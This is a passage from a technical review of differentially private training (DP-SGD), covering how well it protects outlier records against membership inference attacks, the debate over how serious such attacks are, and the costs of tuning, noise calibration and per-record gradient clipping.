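L2 penalties and dropout, which did best in the earlier average-case comparisons, were not among the five defences. The undefended model had an L2 penalty of 0.0005 and trained on flipped and shifted copies of the images, yet it leaked every canary. A penalty of the usual strength therefore apparently doesn't protect unusual records, though a stronger one might. RelaxLoss is the closest of the five to an ordinary regulariser, since it prevents the model from fitting the training data too well on average. Its result suggests that this may not protect individual records, because the model can memorise one image in a batch even when the batch's average loss is high.

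Clipping limits the influence of mislabelled and unusual records most, which probably explains why DP-SGD outperformed the other defences by a larger margin on canaries than on ordinary images.

Aerni and colleagues may also have understated how much DP-SGD leaks. They reported the worst result from three kinds of canary (wrong labels, ImageNet images and plain uniform images), but they attacked DP-SGD only with LiRA, because they knew of no better attack on the finished model. In Brännvall's later experiments, a simpler attack was slightly stronger than LiRA when there was a lot of noise. Aerni and colleagues used little noise, so the difference may not matter much, but they did use tailored attacks on the five other defences where an obvious one existed. Their comparison also used only one dataset of small photographs.

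The protection reduced accuracy. The undefended network had 94.1% accuracy, so the 91% version lost three points and the 88% version almost six. When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD towards 92%, accuracy rose by 0.7 points, but leakage on canaries rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. At that level SELENA was more accurate and leaked less, though neither method is suitable for sensitive data.

### A contrary result on outliers

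Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their CIFAR-100 experiments with a pre-trained network, DP-SGD left outlier members more exposed than ordinary training or SAM did, but protected outlier non-members better. They consider this a serious problem because revealing that someone was in the training data is usually more harmful than revealing that someone was not.

The disagreement comes largely from what they count as an outlier. They trained each model ten times and called a record an outlier if the loss threshold attack was right about it in all ten runs. On their graphs, between 40% and 90% of records are outliers by this definition, whereas Aerni and colleagues were looking for the few most exposed records in 50,000.

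Another problem is that the attack classifies easy photographs as members whether or not the network trained on them, so an easy member counts as an outlier even though the attacker has learned nothing about it. If DP-SGD keeps the network from memorising a mislabelled member, that member has a high loss and the attack classifies it as a non-member. Many of the member outliers are therefore probably ordinary records that no good attack could identify.

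Liu and colleagues found more outliers among members and fewer among non-members with DP-SGD than with SAM, which could come from a shift in the attack's threshold. Any change that makes the attack answer "member" more often has this effect. In the extreme case, an attack that called every record a member would make all members outliers and no non-members. When Liu and colleagues averaged the two counts, all the methods had about the same share of outliers at a given accuracy. Clipping could cause the shift by leaving a few hard records with very high losses. These would raise the average training loss, which the attack uses as its threshold, so more members and non-members would fall below it and be called members. Nobody has tested this explanation.

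Liu and colleagues may still be right about SAM, which Aerni and colleagues did not include. A study could settle this by attacking SAM with LiRA and canaries and comparing it with a DP-SGD network of the same accuracy, trained with larger batches than Liu and colleagues used.

### Outliers in models that do not overfit

Preventing overfitting does not protect every record. Khalil and colleagues studied the records that an attacker could still identify at a low false positive rate in models that generalise well. These were often outliers within their own class, either noisy or hard to classify. They lay far from the centre of their class in the network's internal features. Using a technique that highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction, the researchers found that the network tended to rely on irrelevant parts of the picture for these outliers.

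This fits the examples from CIFAR-10, and it explains why a small train-test gap offers little reassurance to people with unusual records. The gap depends mostly on the many typical records. A model can treat those the same way whether or not it trained on them and still memorise a few unusual ones.

Khalil and colleagues suggest protecting only the exposed records, by adjusting the model's outputs for records far from their class centre. Similarly, Modi and colleagues' filter drops the records with the most extreme gradients. Such methods should reduce accuracy less than adding noise for all records, but the developer has to know which records to protect.

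Identifying the most exposed records is hard because LiRA's list of them changes from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez got more stable results by ranking records by how far apart their "in" and "out" scores were, but the top few still varied between runs. A developer who audits once and protects the records on the list will probably miss some exposed ones.

### Why rare cases have to be memorised

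Protecting outliers may unavoidably reduce accuracy. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that if the data has a long tail of rare cases, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to be as accurate as possible. Aerni and colleagues cite this as a likely reason why no defence protected their canaries at very high accuracy.

Suppose a collection of photographs includes 1,000 rare kinds, such as boats on land, and each kind makes up one photograph in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000, about 370 of these kinds appear exactly once. About 0.7% of new photographs belong to those 370 kinds. To classify them correctly, the model has to learn each kind from its only example. If it can't learn anything from a single photograph, it loses up to 0.7 points of accuracy.

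A model that learns from a single photograph of a rare kind will behave differently depending on whether that photograph was in the training data. LiRA detects this difference, so the model's accuracy on rare kinds and its leakage come from the same source.

Training also can't separate rare cases from mistakes, because both look like single records that disagree with the rest of the data. A method that memorises a boat on land, which helps the model recognise future boats on land, will also tend to memorise a person wrongly labelled "truck", which doesn't help. A developer can correct wrong labels by hand, which improves accuracy and removes some of the most exposed records, but this doesn't protect people who really are unusual.

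If Feldman is right, a defence can't hide every record and also keep the best possible accuracy. His argument doesn't establish how much accuracy would be lost, which depends on how much of the data is in the tail. Regularisation can still improve both accuracy and privacy in a model that overfits badly, because much of what such a model memorises is useless. The two goals conflict over the last few points of accuracy, which fits the sudden failure of DP-SGD between 91% and 92%.

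Training on public data first can remove the need to memorise unusual private records. A network that has already learned about boats on land from public photographs doesn't have to memorise a private photograph of one. Aerni and colleagues excluded public data from their comparison. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, the pre-trained CIFAR-10 network was the most accurate and leaked least on average. A rare disease, however, may have no public examples.

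### The case that these attacks are a weak threat

Jebreel and colleagues think the concern is exaggerated. They propose five conditions that an attack must meet together to be a real threat:

- The training data could reveal something sensitive. For facts other than membership, they say this requires data that covers a whole population, as described at the start, and no two people who match what the attacker knows but differ in the secret.
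- The model doesn't overfit, with a train-test gap of at most ten points.
- The model is good enough to be deployed, with accuracy within 5% of the best known result.
- The attack makes almost no false accusations, and at least 95% of the people it flags are members even when only one in ten candidates is.
- The attack doesn't cost too much. An attack that needs two or more extra models counts as expensive.

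They applied the last four conditions to 13 well-known attacks, which the original papers had tested on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. The papers gave enough information to calculate the train-test gap for only 37 combinations, and the gap was ten points or less in ten of those. The target model was competitive in 12 of the 50 combinations where they could check. The attack was reliable in 16 of the 61. Eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation. No attack met all four conditions on any dataset.

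From this they conclude that the accuracy lost to differential privacy is unjustified. They say that in medicine even a 1% drop can have serious consequences, particularly for rare diseases. They advise developers to check whether the data could disclose anything sensitive and, if it couldn't, to leave out privacy protection that reduces accuracy. If it could, they recommend avoiding overfitting and treating the risky features of the data directly, for example by training on only a sample of the population or replacing unusual values with artificial ones.

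The re-evaluation of LiRA by Jebreel and Sánchez supports part of this case. In most tests, the attacker sets the threshold using the target model's scores on records whose membership is already known. A real attacker can't do that and has to estimate the threshold from shadow models. When Jebreel and Sánchez did this for the regularised CIFAR-10 network, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between models. If one candidate record in ten was a member, the attack's precision, the share of records it identified as members that really were, averaged 91%. If one in a hundred was a member, precision was 67%. For the pre-trained network, precision was 71% at one in ten. For the ordinary overfitted networks, precision hardly fell.

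They argue that an accused person could plausibly deny being in such a dataset, but accept that imperfect accusations may still point an attacker towards people worth investigating.

### Problems with this argument

Jebreel and colleagues are right that many published attacks target poor models, and that a test with equal numbers of members and non-members overstates the danger. Their survey is weaker evidence that a strong attack on a good model is impossible, because it shows only that nobody had published one that met all of their conditions. Many of the experiments they counted were not designed to meet those conditions.

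Some of the conditions are also demanding. The best known accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, so a network with 92% accuracy counts as too poor to attack, though a hospital with a few thousand scans may have to accept a model much further from the best possible. The limit on computation excludes LiRA as impractical, but at the speed Carlini and colleagues reported, training 256 shadow models for CIFAR takes only about 26 hours on one machine. The objection to LiRA's computation is much stronger for a large language model.

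Plausible deniability doesn't help much when membership is the secret. Suppose one in a hundred people on a list was in an HIV study, and the attack raises the probability for one of them from 1% to 67%. No court would accept this as proof, but an employer or a relative might still act on it.

These figures are averages, so they can hide poor protection of the most exposed records. The regularised CIFAR-10 network of Jebreel and Sánchez had a true positive rate of 2.7% at a 0.1% false positive rate. In tests by Aerni and colleagues, RelaxLoss had a lower rate on ordinary images but still exposed three quarters of the canaries. The regularised network might protect its most unusual images much better than RelaxLoss does, but its average rate can't show whether it does.

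### Privacy for each person

Aerni and colleagues argue that a model should protect each individual's privacy. Someone whose record has leaked has little reason to care whether the model also leaks 0.1% or 10% of the others.

Moritz Knolle, Daniel Rückert and others at the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere made the same argument in a 2026 audit of medical models. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* quotes Knolle as saying, "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning." The team attacked models trained on seven large clinical datasets, which included medical images, electrocardiograms and health records, according to Nature Asia. The abstract, published by MCML, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, reports near-perfect attacks on individual patients even where the overall result was close to random guessing. The attacks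 failed for a large part of the data, according to the university's own account (TUM, 2026).

Both sides appeal to European data protection law. Jebreel and colleagues cite the rule that risk assessments should consider the means an attacker is reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time required, and conclude that expensive attacks matter little. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links the same standard to the ability to single out a person, and therefore argues for measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

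*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) doesn't treat membership as a privacy risk in itself, particularly when the developer has removed names from the data, though it notes that a successful attack can reveal where the patient received care. The risk depends on how much the attacker must already know about the patient. If a prompt containing a unique diagnosis is enough to reveal membership, the patient is at significant risk. The danger is therefore greatest for people with unusual records, who are also the people a model is most likely to memorise.

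Memorisation can also harm patients when there is no attacker. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on each of four medical datasets, using the past records of a random half of the patients for each model. They then compared predictions on each patient's later records between models that had and had not trained on that patient's past records. Models trained on a patient's records from when they were healthy were more likely to miss a new illness. When the patient's health had not changed, these models looked more accurate than they were.

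As with membership inference, the average effect of training on a patient's past records was small, but for some later records the predicted probability of a condition changed by more than 70 percentage points. In one collection of electrocardiograms, Knolle and colleagues still found an effect more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. The effect also depended heavily on the type of model. On emergency department records, predictions changed significantly for 2.25% of later records with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but for only 0.04% with logistic regression.

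This weakens the argument that a developer can ignore memorisation when attacks are impractical, because being able to deny that their records were used for training doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis is missed. Clipping should also reduce this bias, but less for patients with many records in the training data, because it limits each record separately.

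## The extra hyperparameters and what tuning them costs

On CIFAR-10, the DP-SGD networks of Aerni and colleagues reached 88% to 91% accuracy with very little noise, while those of Blanco-Justicia and colleagues stayed below 50% even at ε ≈ 483. The two studies used different networks and different amounts of tuning. Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings the developer chooses before training. DP-SGD has more of them than ordinary training and is more sensitive to bad choices.

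### What the developer has to set

Differentially private training adds two hyperparameters, the clipping norm and the noise multiplier. The other settings in the table also exist in ordinary training, but their best values change.

| Setting | What is different with DP-SGD |
|---|---|
| Clipping norm C | A small C slows and biases learning, and a large C brings more noise |
| Noise multiplier σ | Together with the batch size and the number of steps, it determines ε |
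| Batch size | A larger batch makes the noise in the averaged gradient smaller |
| Learning rate | It multiplies the noise as well as the gradient |
| Number of steps | Every extra step uses up privacy |
| Normalisation layers | Batch normalisation mixes records, so the network needs another kind |
| Activation function | The best choice can differ from the one for ordinary training |
| Augmentation | Each record's gradient can be an average over several altered copies |

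Each unit of the network applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to its input. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists the activation function among the settings to which DP-SGD is highly sensitive. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which the best activation function for private training was not the best for ordinary training. With augmentation, the developer averages the gradients of each example's copies before clipping, so the copies together make one contribution of length at most C, and ε stays the same.

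### Why settings copied from ordinary training fail

Batch size is one example. In ordinary training with a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data), larger batches usually leave accuracy unchanged or lower it, so speed is the main reason to use them. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) found that with DP-SGD, larger batches raise accuracy once the developer has retuned the other settings. In the same experiments, each batch size had its own best number of steps, and the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size only while batches were small.

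*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) argues that batch size hardly matters if the number of epochs is fixed and the learning rate grows in proportion to the batch. If one step replaces k steps, with the batch and learning rate both k times as large, it needs a noise multiplier about √k times as large for the same ε. The noise in its update is then about k · √k / k = √k times that of one small step, and the noise from k small steps adds up to the same amount. This is compatible with the 2022 results because those experiments let the number of epochs vary, and large batches worked best with more epochs.

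The best values of the clipping norm C and the learning rate also depend on each other. If nearly every gradient is longer than C, halving C halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, and doubling the learning rate then restores the original update. A developer who finds that C = 1 works best at one learning rate therefore knows little about the best C at another. Trying every combination of five values each for C, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps would take 625 training runs.

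### Six runs to reach ε = 0.1

Ordinary training often continues until the loss stops improving. With DP-SGD, the developer needs to know the number of steps to calculate the σ for a target ε, but σ affects how many steps the model needs. To demonstrate the problem on CIFAR-10 with a target of ε = 0.1, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues guessed the number of epochs, calculated σ, and trained until the training loss had hardly changed for three epochs in a row. They then used the resulting number of epochs as their next guess.

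| Planned epochs | σ | Epochs until the loss settled | ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.92 | 72 | 0.2704 | 25% |
| 72 | 15.75 | 12 | 0.0878 | 10% |
| 12 | 6.48 | 85 | 0.2681 | 26% |
| 85 | 17.10 | 40 | 0.0966 | 15% |
| 40 | 11.75 | 48 | 0.1179 | 18% |
| 48 | 12.87 | 28 | 0.0999 | 12% |

The first run took 72 epochs instead of 10, so ε was far above the target. Planning for 72 epochs nearly tripled the noise, and the network stopped improving after 12 epochs without learning anything. The sixth run was the first to reach the target ε, but its accuracy was 12% on a task where guessing gives 10%.

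The true privacy loss was also higher than ε = 0.0999, because all six runs used the same private images and each run influenced the noise in the next. The six ε values add up to about 0.94, more than nine times the target, though a tighter accountant might give a somewhat smaller total. The stopping rule is also a problem because it uses the training loss, while the usual accounting assumes that the number of steps doesn't depend on the data.

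A developer can avoid the loop by choosing the batch size and the number of epochs in advance, calculating σ once, and training for exactly that many epochs. The guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) recommends this order, followed by a search over learning rates. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues did much the same in their main experiments, with 50 planned epochs. Their target of ε = 0.5 gave an actual ε of 0.5, and their target of 0.1 gave 0.112.

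Choosing the wrong number of epochs does limited damage, because the σ needed for a given ε grows only with the square root of the number of steps. In the table, 10 epochs require a σ of 5.92 and 40 epochs 11.75, about twice as much.

### What the tuning itself can reveal

A developer who tunes on private data trains many models and releases the best one. The private records influence which model is chosen, so the choice can leak information.

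Papernot and Steinke showed that a tuned hyperparameter can reveal information about the training data, using a simple classifier and 40 made-up data points. The classifier's one hyperparameter controls how heavily training penalises mistakes. When they added eight identical outliers to one class, the best value was about 8. Without the outliers, raising the value only made the classifier worse. Anyone who knew the chosen value could therefore guess whether the outliers were in the data. The example is artificial, since the dataset is tiny, the outlier is repeated, and the tuning used no privacy protection.

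Training every candidate with DP-SGD helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018) shows that if each of K runs has a guarantee of ε, the best of them may have a guarantee of only Kε. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of giving a poor model if a certain patient's record is in the data and a 5% chance if it isn't, which is possible at ε ≈ 0.69. The best of ten models is poor only if all ten are, which is very unlikely either way but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely with the record as without it.

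The solution is to make the number of runs random. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) sets out the standard procedure:

1. Draw the number of runs at random from a chosen distribution.
2. For each run, pick one of the candidate settings at random and train a model privately with it.
3. Score each model, for example by its accuracy on held-out data.
4. Release only the model with the best score.

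A poor result may now simply mean that there was only one run. If the number of runs follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 10, a poor result in the example is only about 2.1 times as likely with the record as without it.

Liu and Talwar prove that if the number of runs is drawn from a geometric distribution, the total privacy loss is at most 3ε, whatever the expected number of runs. The bound falls to 2ε if the developer knows what score to aim for and stops at the first model that reaches it, and they show that a factor of two is unavoidable in general. Papernot and Steinke reach 2ε without a known target by using a different distribution. They also extend the analysis to the kind of guarantee DP-SGD gives, where the privacy loss rises slowly with the expected number of runs. They conclude that ε "may double or even triple" after tuning.

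Because the number of runs is random, the developer may get only one, with random settings. In many of these distributions, one is the most likely number. When Papernot and Steinke tuned the learning rate of an MNIST network, a Poisson distribution gave the best results for a given total ε, although it occasionally gives no runs.

Later methods relax some of these restrictions. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes one, DP-HyPO, that uses the results of earlier runs to choose which hyperparameters to try next. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) extends private selection to guarantees whose ε depends on the outcome of the run. Tuning on public data uses none of the privacy budget, but it only works if the public data resembles the private data.

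### Does this matter when ε is already vacuous?

The increase in ε from tuning is serious when the guarantee is strong. At ε = 2, an attacker can find at most 0.74% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. If tuning triples ε to 6, that limit rises to 40%. Tripling ε changes nothing for the DP-SGD networks of Aerni and colleagues, where it was already in the thousands or more. For these networks, tuning on private data matters only if it makes real attacks more successful.

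Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, tested this by fine-tuning image networks, pre-trained on public photographs, on 50 or 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They trained without privacy and at ε = 8 and ε = 1. They tuned the batch size and learning rate, and for private training also the clipping bound C. In one version they tuned on the training images, and in the other on separate images from the same source. They then attacked the final models with two variants of LiRA that do not require knowing the hyperparameters.

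The attacks worked about equally well in both versions. Tuning on the training images significantly increased leakage in three comparisons, all for models trained without differential privacy, but none of these increases remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the proven bounds on the privacy loss from tuning are probably loose.

They also caution that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. They tuned only two or three hyperparameters and assumed that the developer publishes the model but not its settings. They measured leakage over all the images together, so a few unusual records could have influenced the tuning without affecting the results much.

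Keeping the settings secret does not by itself protect a model. One of the two attacks tries many settings for its shadow models and keeps those whose losses look most like the target's. Against models trained without differential privacy, it did nearly as well as an attacker who knew the true settings. Choosing the most accurate settings for the shadow models instead found, on average, only a quarter as many members at a 0.1% false positive rate. An auditor who does this could therefore seriously underestimate the leakage.

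Tuning with a vacuous guarantee mainly takes extra computation. No proof shows which settings are safe, so the developer has to attack models trained with each one. Aerni and colleagues used 64 models per evaluation, and at that rate comparing 20 settings would take 1,280 training runs. The lowest measured leakage may be partly due to luck, so the developer should measure leakage for that setting again on new models.

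### Rules that shorten the search

Most of the shortcuts keep the amount of noise in each update constant while making the training run cheaper. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, found that ε depends almost entirely on one number when σ is above about 2:

η = q√S / (√2 · σ), with ε ≈ η² + 2η√(ln(1/δ))

Here q is the probability that a record enters a batch and S is the number of steps. Apart from a factor of √2, η is the same ratio that compares a single record's total contribution with the noise. For q = 0.01, S = 2,500, σ = 2.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, η is 0.14 and ε is about 1. When σ is below 2, the true ε is much larger than the formula gives.

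Dividing the batch size and σ by the same number leaves η and the noise in the averaged gradient unchanged, so the network should train in much the same way. Sander and colleagues used this to tune a network on ImageNet. They searched with batches of 128 and a σ of about 0.02 instead of batches of 16,384 and a σ of 2.5, which took 128 times less computation, then trained once at full size with the best settings. After they also adjusted the batch size and number of steps, the network reached 39.2% accuracy at ε = 8, up from the previous best of 32.4%. Small and large batches did not match perfectly on ImageNet, where accuracy fell steadily as batch size grew, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy hardly changed.

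The method saves computation but not privacy. With σ ≈ 0.02, the search runs have no meaningful guarantee, and ε = 8 applies only to the final run. Because the small-batch and large-batch runs have the same η, a record should stand out from the noise equally in both finished models, even though their ε values are very different. The finished models may therefore be about equally hard to attack, but Sander and colleagues did not test this.

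Other rules use a smaller dataset or a smaller model:

- **Less data.** *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (2023) describes tuning on a random subset of m of the n records. The developer then multiplies the best learning rate by n/m and leaves C, σ, q and the number of steps unchanged. A learning rate of 0.1 found on 5,000 records becomes 1 on 50,000. The batch is ten times as large, so the noise in the average is a tenth as large, and the higher learning rate restores it.
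- **A narrower network.** Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, transfer the learning rate from a small network to a wide one. The usual rules for this fail because noise grows with a layer's width and clipped gradients don't. The learning rate can't correct this, since it scales both equally. Their solution is to add more noise to the small network until its noise-to-gradient ratio matches that of the large one. For layers 256 and 4,096 units wide, this means four times the noise.
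- **Fewer combinations.** *Improving Differentially Private SGD via Randomly Sparsified Gradients* (2021) gives a rule for momentum μ, which carries part of each update over to the next. Good pairs of C and μ have the same C/(1 − μ), so if C = 0.5 works with μ = 0.9, C = 1 should work with μ = 0.8. The developer can then search along a line instead of a grid.

### Choosing the noise from the attack risk

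The usual way to choose σ is to pick ε, often between 2 and 10, and calculate the σ that achieves it. Developers can then convert ε into a limit on how well an attack can succeed. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez et al., 2024) shows that this conversion exaggerates the risk, because the limit has to hold for the leakiest procedure with the given ε and δ, and DP-SGD leaks less. DP-SGD has a different ε for every δ, and these guarantees together limit an attacker much more than any one of them does.

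The table compares the limits from ε alone with the exact limits for a single release with Gaussian noise that has the same ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. The Gaussian limits approximate those for DP-SGD when there are many steps and σ is not too small.

| ε | Largest advantage, from ε | Largest advantage, Gaussian | TPR at 0.1% FPR, from ε | TPR at 0.1% FPR, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
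| 4 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 99.97% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 100% | 64% |

At ε = 8, DP-SGD therefore guarantees more than the limit from ε alone suggests, which may partly explain why attacks fail on models trained at about that level. It doesn't fully explain the failure, since even the tighter limit allows a train-test gap of 60 points, and Modi and colleagues measured only 4.4. When ε is in the hundreds or thousands, both limits are vacuous.

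Kulynych and colleagues calculate the exact limits on attacks against DP-SGD and search for the smallest σ that keeps the attacker's true positive rate below a chosen level at a chosen false positive rate. This needed as little as half the noise of the usual method. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify sentiment, accuracy was up to 18 points higher for the same limit on attacks.

A developer could also set a limit on the attacker's advantage. This reduced the noise by a factor of up to 3.5, but Kulynych and colleagues warn against it because it can allow more successful attacks at low false positive rates. Their experiments used false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so a developer worried about the most exposed people should choose a rate below 1%.

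Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, replace the search with a formula. They study a version of DP-SGD in which each record enters exactly one randomly chosen step per epoch. With M steps per epoch and E epochs, and equal numbers of members and non-members, they prove that

attack accuracy ≤ ½ + ¼ · √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1)

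The term e^(1/σ²) − 1 measures how much a record would stand out if the attacker knew which step it was in. The attacker doesn't know this, so the formula divides the term by M. The power E accounts for the repeated epochs. To limit attack accuracy to 55% with 100 steps per epoch, σ has to be 1.74 for 10 epochs and 2.36 for 20. The developer has to fix M and E before training, which also prevents the loop that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues encountered.

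The formula gives 15% to 25% more noise than necessary in Ertan and van Dijk's training experiments. Their slower exact calculation takes about ten seconds and raised average model accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 points on four tasks. Their attacks on a ResNet-18 trained with the formula's σ were about 51% accurate, below the 55% limit. An attack on a simple linear model built to be easy to attack came close to the exact limit, so the exact calculation can't be improved much without further assumptions about the model.

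A limit on attack accuracy limits only the attack's average performance. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to an advantage of 0.1. That limit alone would allow an attacker to find 10.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, more than LiRA found on the undefended CIFAR-10 model of Carlini and colleagues. Gaussian noise with the same advantage allows only about 0.2% at that false positive rate, but the developer has to calculate this separately.

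Better calibration also can't make up for the accuracy lost to a strict limit. With σ set exactly for a 55% limit, which corresponds to an ε of about 1, the ResNet-18 classified only 41% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly on average.

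## Computation: time, memory and batch size

Each tuning run also takes longer with DP-SGD than with ordinary training. Measured slowdowns range from almost none to about 50 times. Most of this variation comes from the software, because the clipping and noise are the same in every case.

### Why clipping slows training

Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they do the same calculation on many records at once. Ordinary training suits them because it only needs the sum of the records' gradients. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, one step works like this:

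1. In the forward pass, the network processes the batch and stores each record's input to the layer, a list of numbers a.
2. In the backward pass, it works back from the loss and finds how each record's loss depends on the layer's output, a second list g.
3. A record's gradient for this layer is a table that multiplies every entry of a by every entry of g.
4. One matrix multiplication gives the sum of these tables over the batch, without writing out any single record's table.

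DP-SGD can't compute only the summed gradient, because it needs the length of each record's gradient before adding them up. The direct method is to store each record's full gradient for every layer, which takes as much memory per record as the model itself. An image network with 86.6 million parameters needs about 346 MB per record at four bytes per number, so a batch of 268 images would need 93 GB for the gradients alone.

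Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, measured the effect on a network of this size. A 40 GB GPU could process 268 images at once in ordinary training, but only 35 with Opacus, the main DP-SGD library for the PyTorch framework. They also timed the parts of a training step, using equally many images for both methods:

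| Part of the step | Ordinary training | DP-SGD with Opacus |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 81 ms | 102 ms |
| Backward pass | 164 ms | 681 ms |
| Clipping and adding up | 0 ms | 27 ms |
| Updating the parameters | 38 ms | 100 ms |

A full training step takes 3.2 times as long with DP-SGD, and the backward pass accounts for 83% of the extra time. Clipping is quick once the per-record gradients exist.

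Developers can use large batches despite the memory limit, because the software can split a batch into pieces, add up the clipped gradients piece by piece, and add the noise once at the end. This gives the same ε and the same update as processing the whole batch at once. A batch of 25,000 images takes 94 pieces in ordinary training and 715 with Opacus, and smaller pieces use the GPU less efficiently.

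### Faster ways to clip

Ghost clipping finds the length of each gradient without writing the gradient out. The length of the table for one layer is the length of a times the length of g. If a is (3, 4) and g is (1, 2, 2), their lengths are 5 and 3, so the table's length is 15. The method then works as follows:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass, and combine the lengths from all layers into each record's total gradient length n.
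2. Multiply each record's loss by C/n if n is greater than C, and leave it alone otherwise.
3. Run a second backward pass on the sum of these scaled losses. Scaling a loss scales its gradient equally, so the result is the sum of the clipped gradients.
4. Add the noise.

Ghost clipping takes a second backward pass but saves nearly all the extra memory. In tests by Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, it let the GPU process 257 images at once, almost as many as in ordinary training. A variant, book-keeping, reuses the stored lists from the first backward pass instead of running a second one, which made it slightly faster but reduced the number of images to 209. Efficient clipping methods like these roughly halved the computation needed for DP-SGD with Opacus.

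McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) describe drawbacks of ghost clipping in *JAX-Privacy*, a paper on Google's DP-SGD library for the JAX framework. Ghost clipping needs special code for each type of layer, and checking that code takes expertise. Mistakes are hard to notice, because a network with faulty clipping trains smoothly and may even be more accurate. Ghost clipping also doesn't shrink the memory the optimiser uses for its own records, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (2025).

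A text of T tokens has one a and one g per token, and its gradient is the sum of T tables. Ghost clipping then has to compare every pair of tokens, so its memory use grows with T², which makes long texts harder to handle. Fast gradient clipping avoids this by writing out per-record gradients for only one layer at a time.

Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the length instead. They multiply the gradient by a random matrix with about 32 columns, which leaves a much narrower table of roughly the same length. Their formulas give the following storage per text for a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs:

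| Method | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient clipping | 4.2 million numbers | 4.2 million |
| Ghost clipping | 2.1 million | 134 million |
| Random estimate | 33,000 | 262,000 |

(The random estimate also needs about 66,000 numbers that all the texts in a batch share.)

The estimate is sometimes too low, which lets a record contribute slightly more than C. The privacy proof allows for this, and the method needs about as much noise as exact clipping. When Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters on long documents, it performed as well as it did with ordinary DP-SGD. They report memory savings of up to 40%, and half the computation for the largest layer.

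A different approach is to compile the code. JAX translates the whole training step, including the per-record gradients, into GPU instructions in advance. But DP-SGD samples records at random, so the batch size changes from step to step, and JAX has to compile the step again for each new size. Both JAX teams solve this by filling batches up to a fixed size with records that don't count towards the update. With this change, the version by Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues took only about 1.2 times as long per image as ordinary training in PyTorch.

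Some fast implementations instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size. The privacy accountant doesn't cover this, so the real guarantee may be much weaker than the stated ε implies. That matters less to a developer who only wants the regularising effect and whose guarantee is already vacuous.

Lower numerical precision can also save time. PyTorch's *Introducing Mixed Precision Training in Opacus* reports early experiments in which lower precision allowed larger batches without making the models worse. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found that the benefit of lower precision for private training shrank again in their largest networks, and they warn that coarser rounding could weaken the privacy guarantee.

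### Measured slowdowns

McKenna and colleagues compared private training in JAX-Privacy and Opacus with ordinary training on a 12 GB GPU. They used networks of about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters, and kept the fastest batch size for each. The table shows how many times longer private training took than ordinary training in the same framework. State space models and transformers both process sequences such as text.

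| Network | Size | JAX-Privacy | Opacus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (images) | Small | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| | Medium | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| | Large | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| State space | Small | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| | Medium | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| | Large | 1.2 | – |
| Transformer | Small | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| | Medium | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| | Large | 1.6 | – |

With the better library, private training takes at most about two and a half times as long as non-private training. Both libraries ran with default settings, so Opacus might have done better with ghost clipping.

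The studies that compared DP-SGD with ordinary regularisers measured very different slowdowns:

| Study | Data | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues | Adult | 46 s | 850 s | 18 times |
| | CIFAR-10 | 88 s | 3,819 s | 43 times |
| Lomurno and Matteucci | CIFAR-10 | 73 s | 2,897 s | 40 times |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 77 s | 3,967 s | 51 times |
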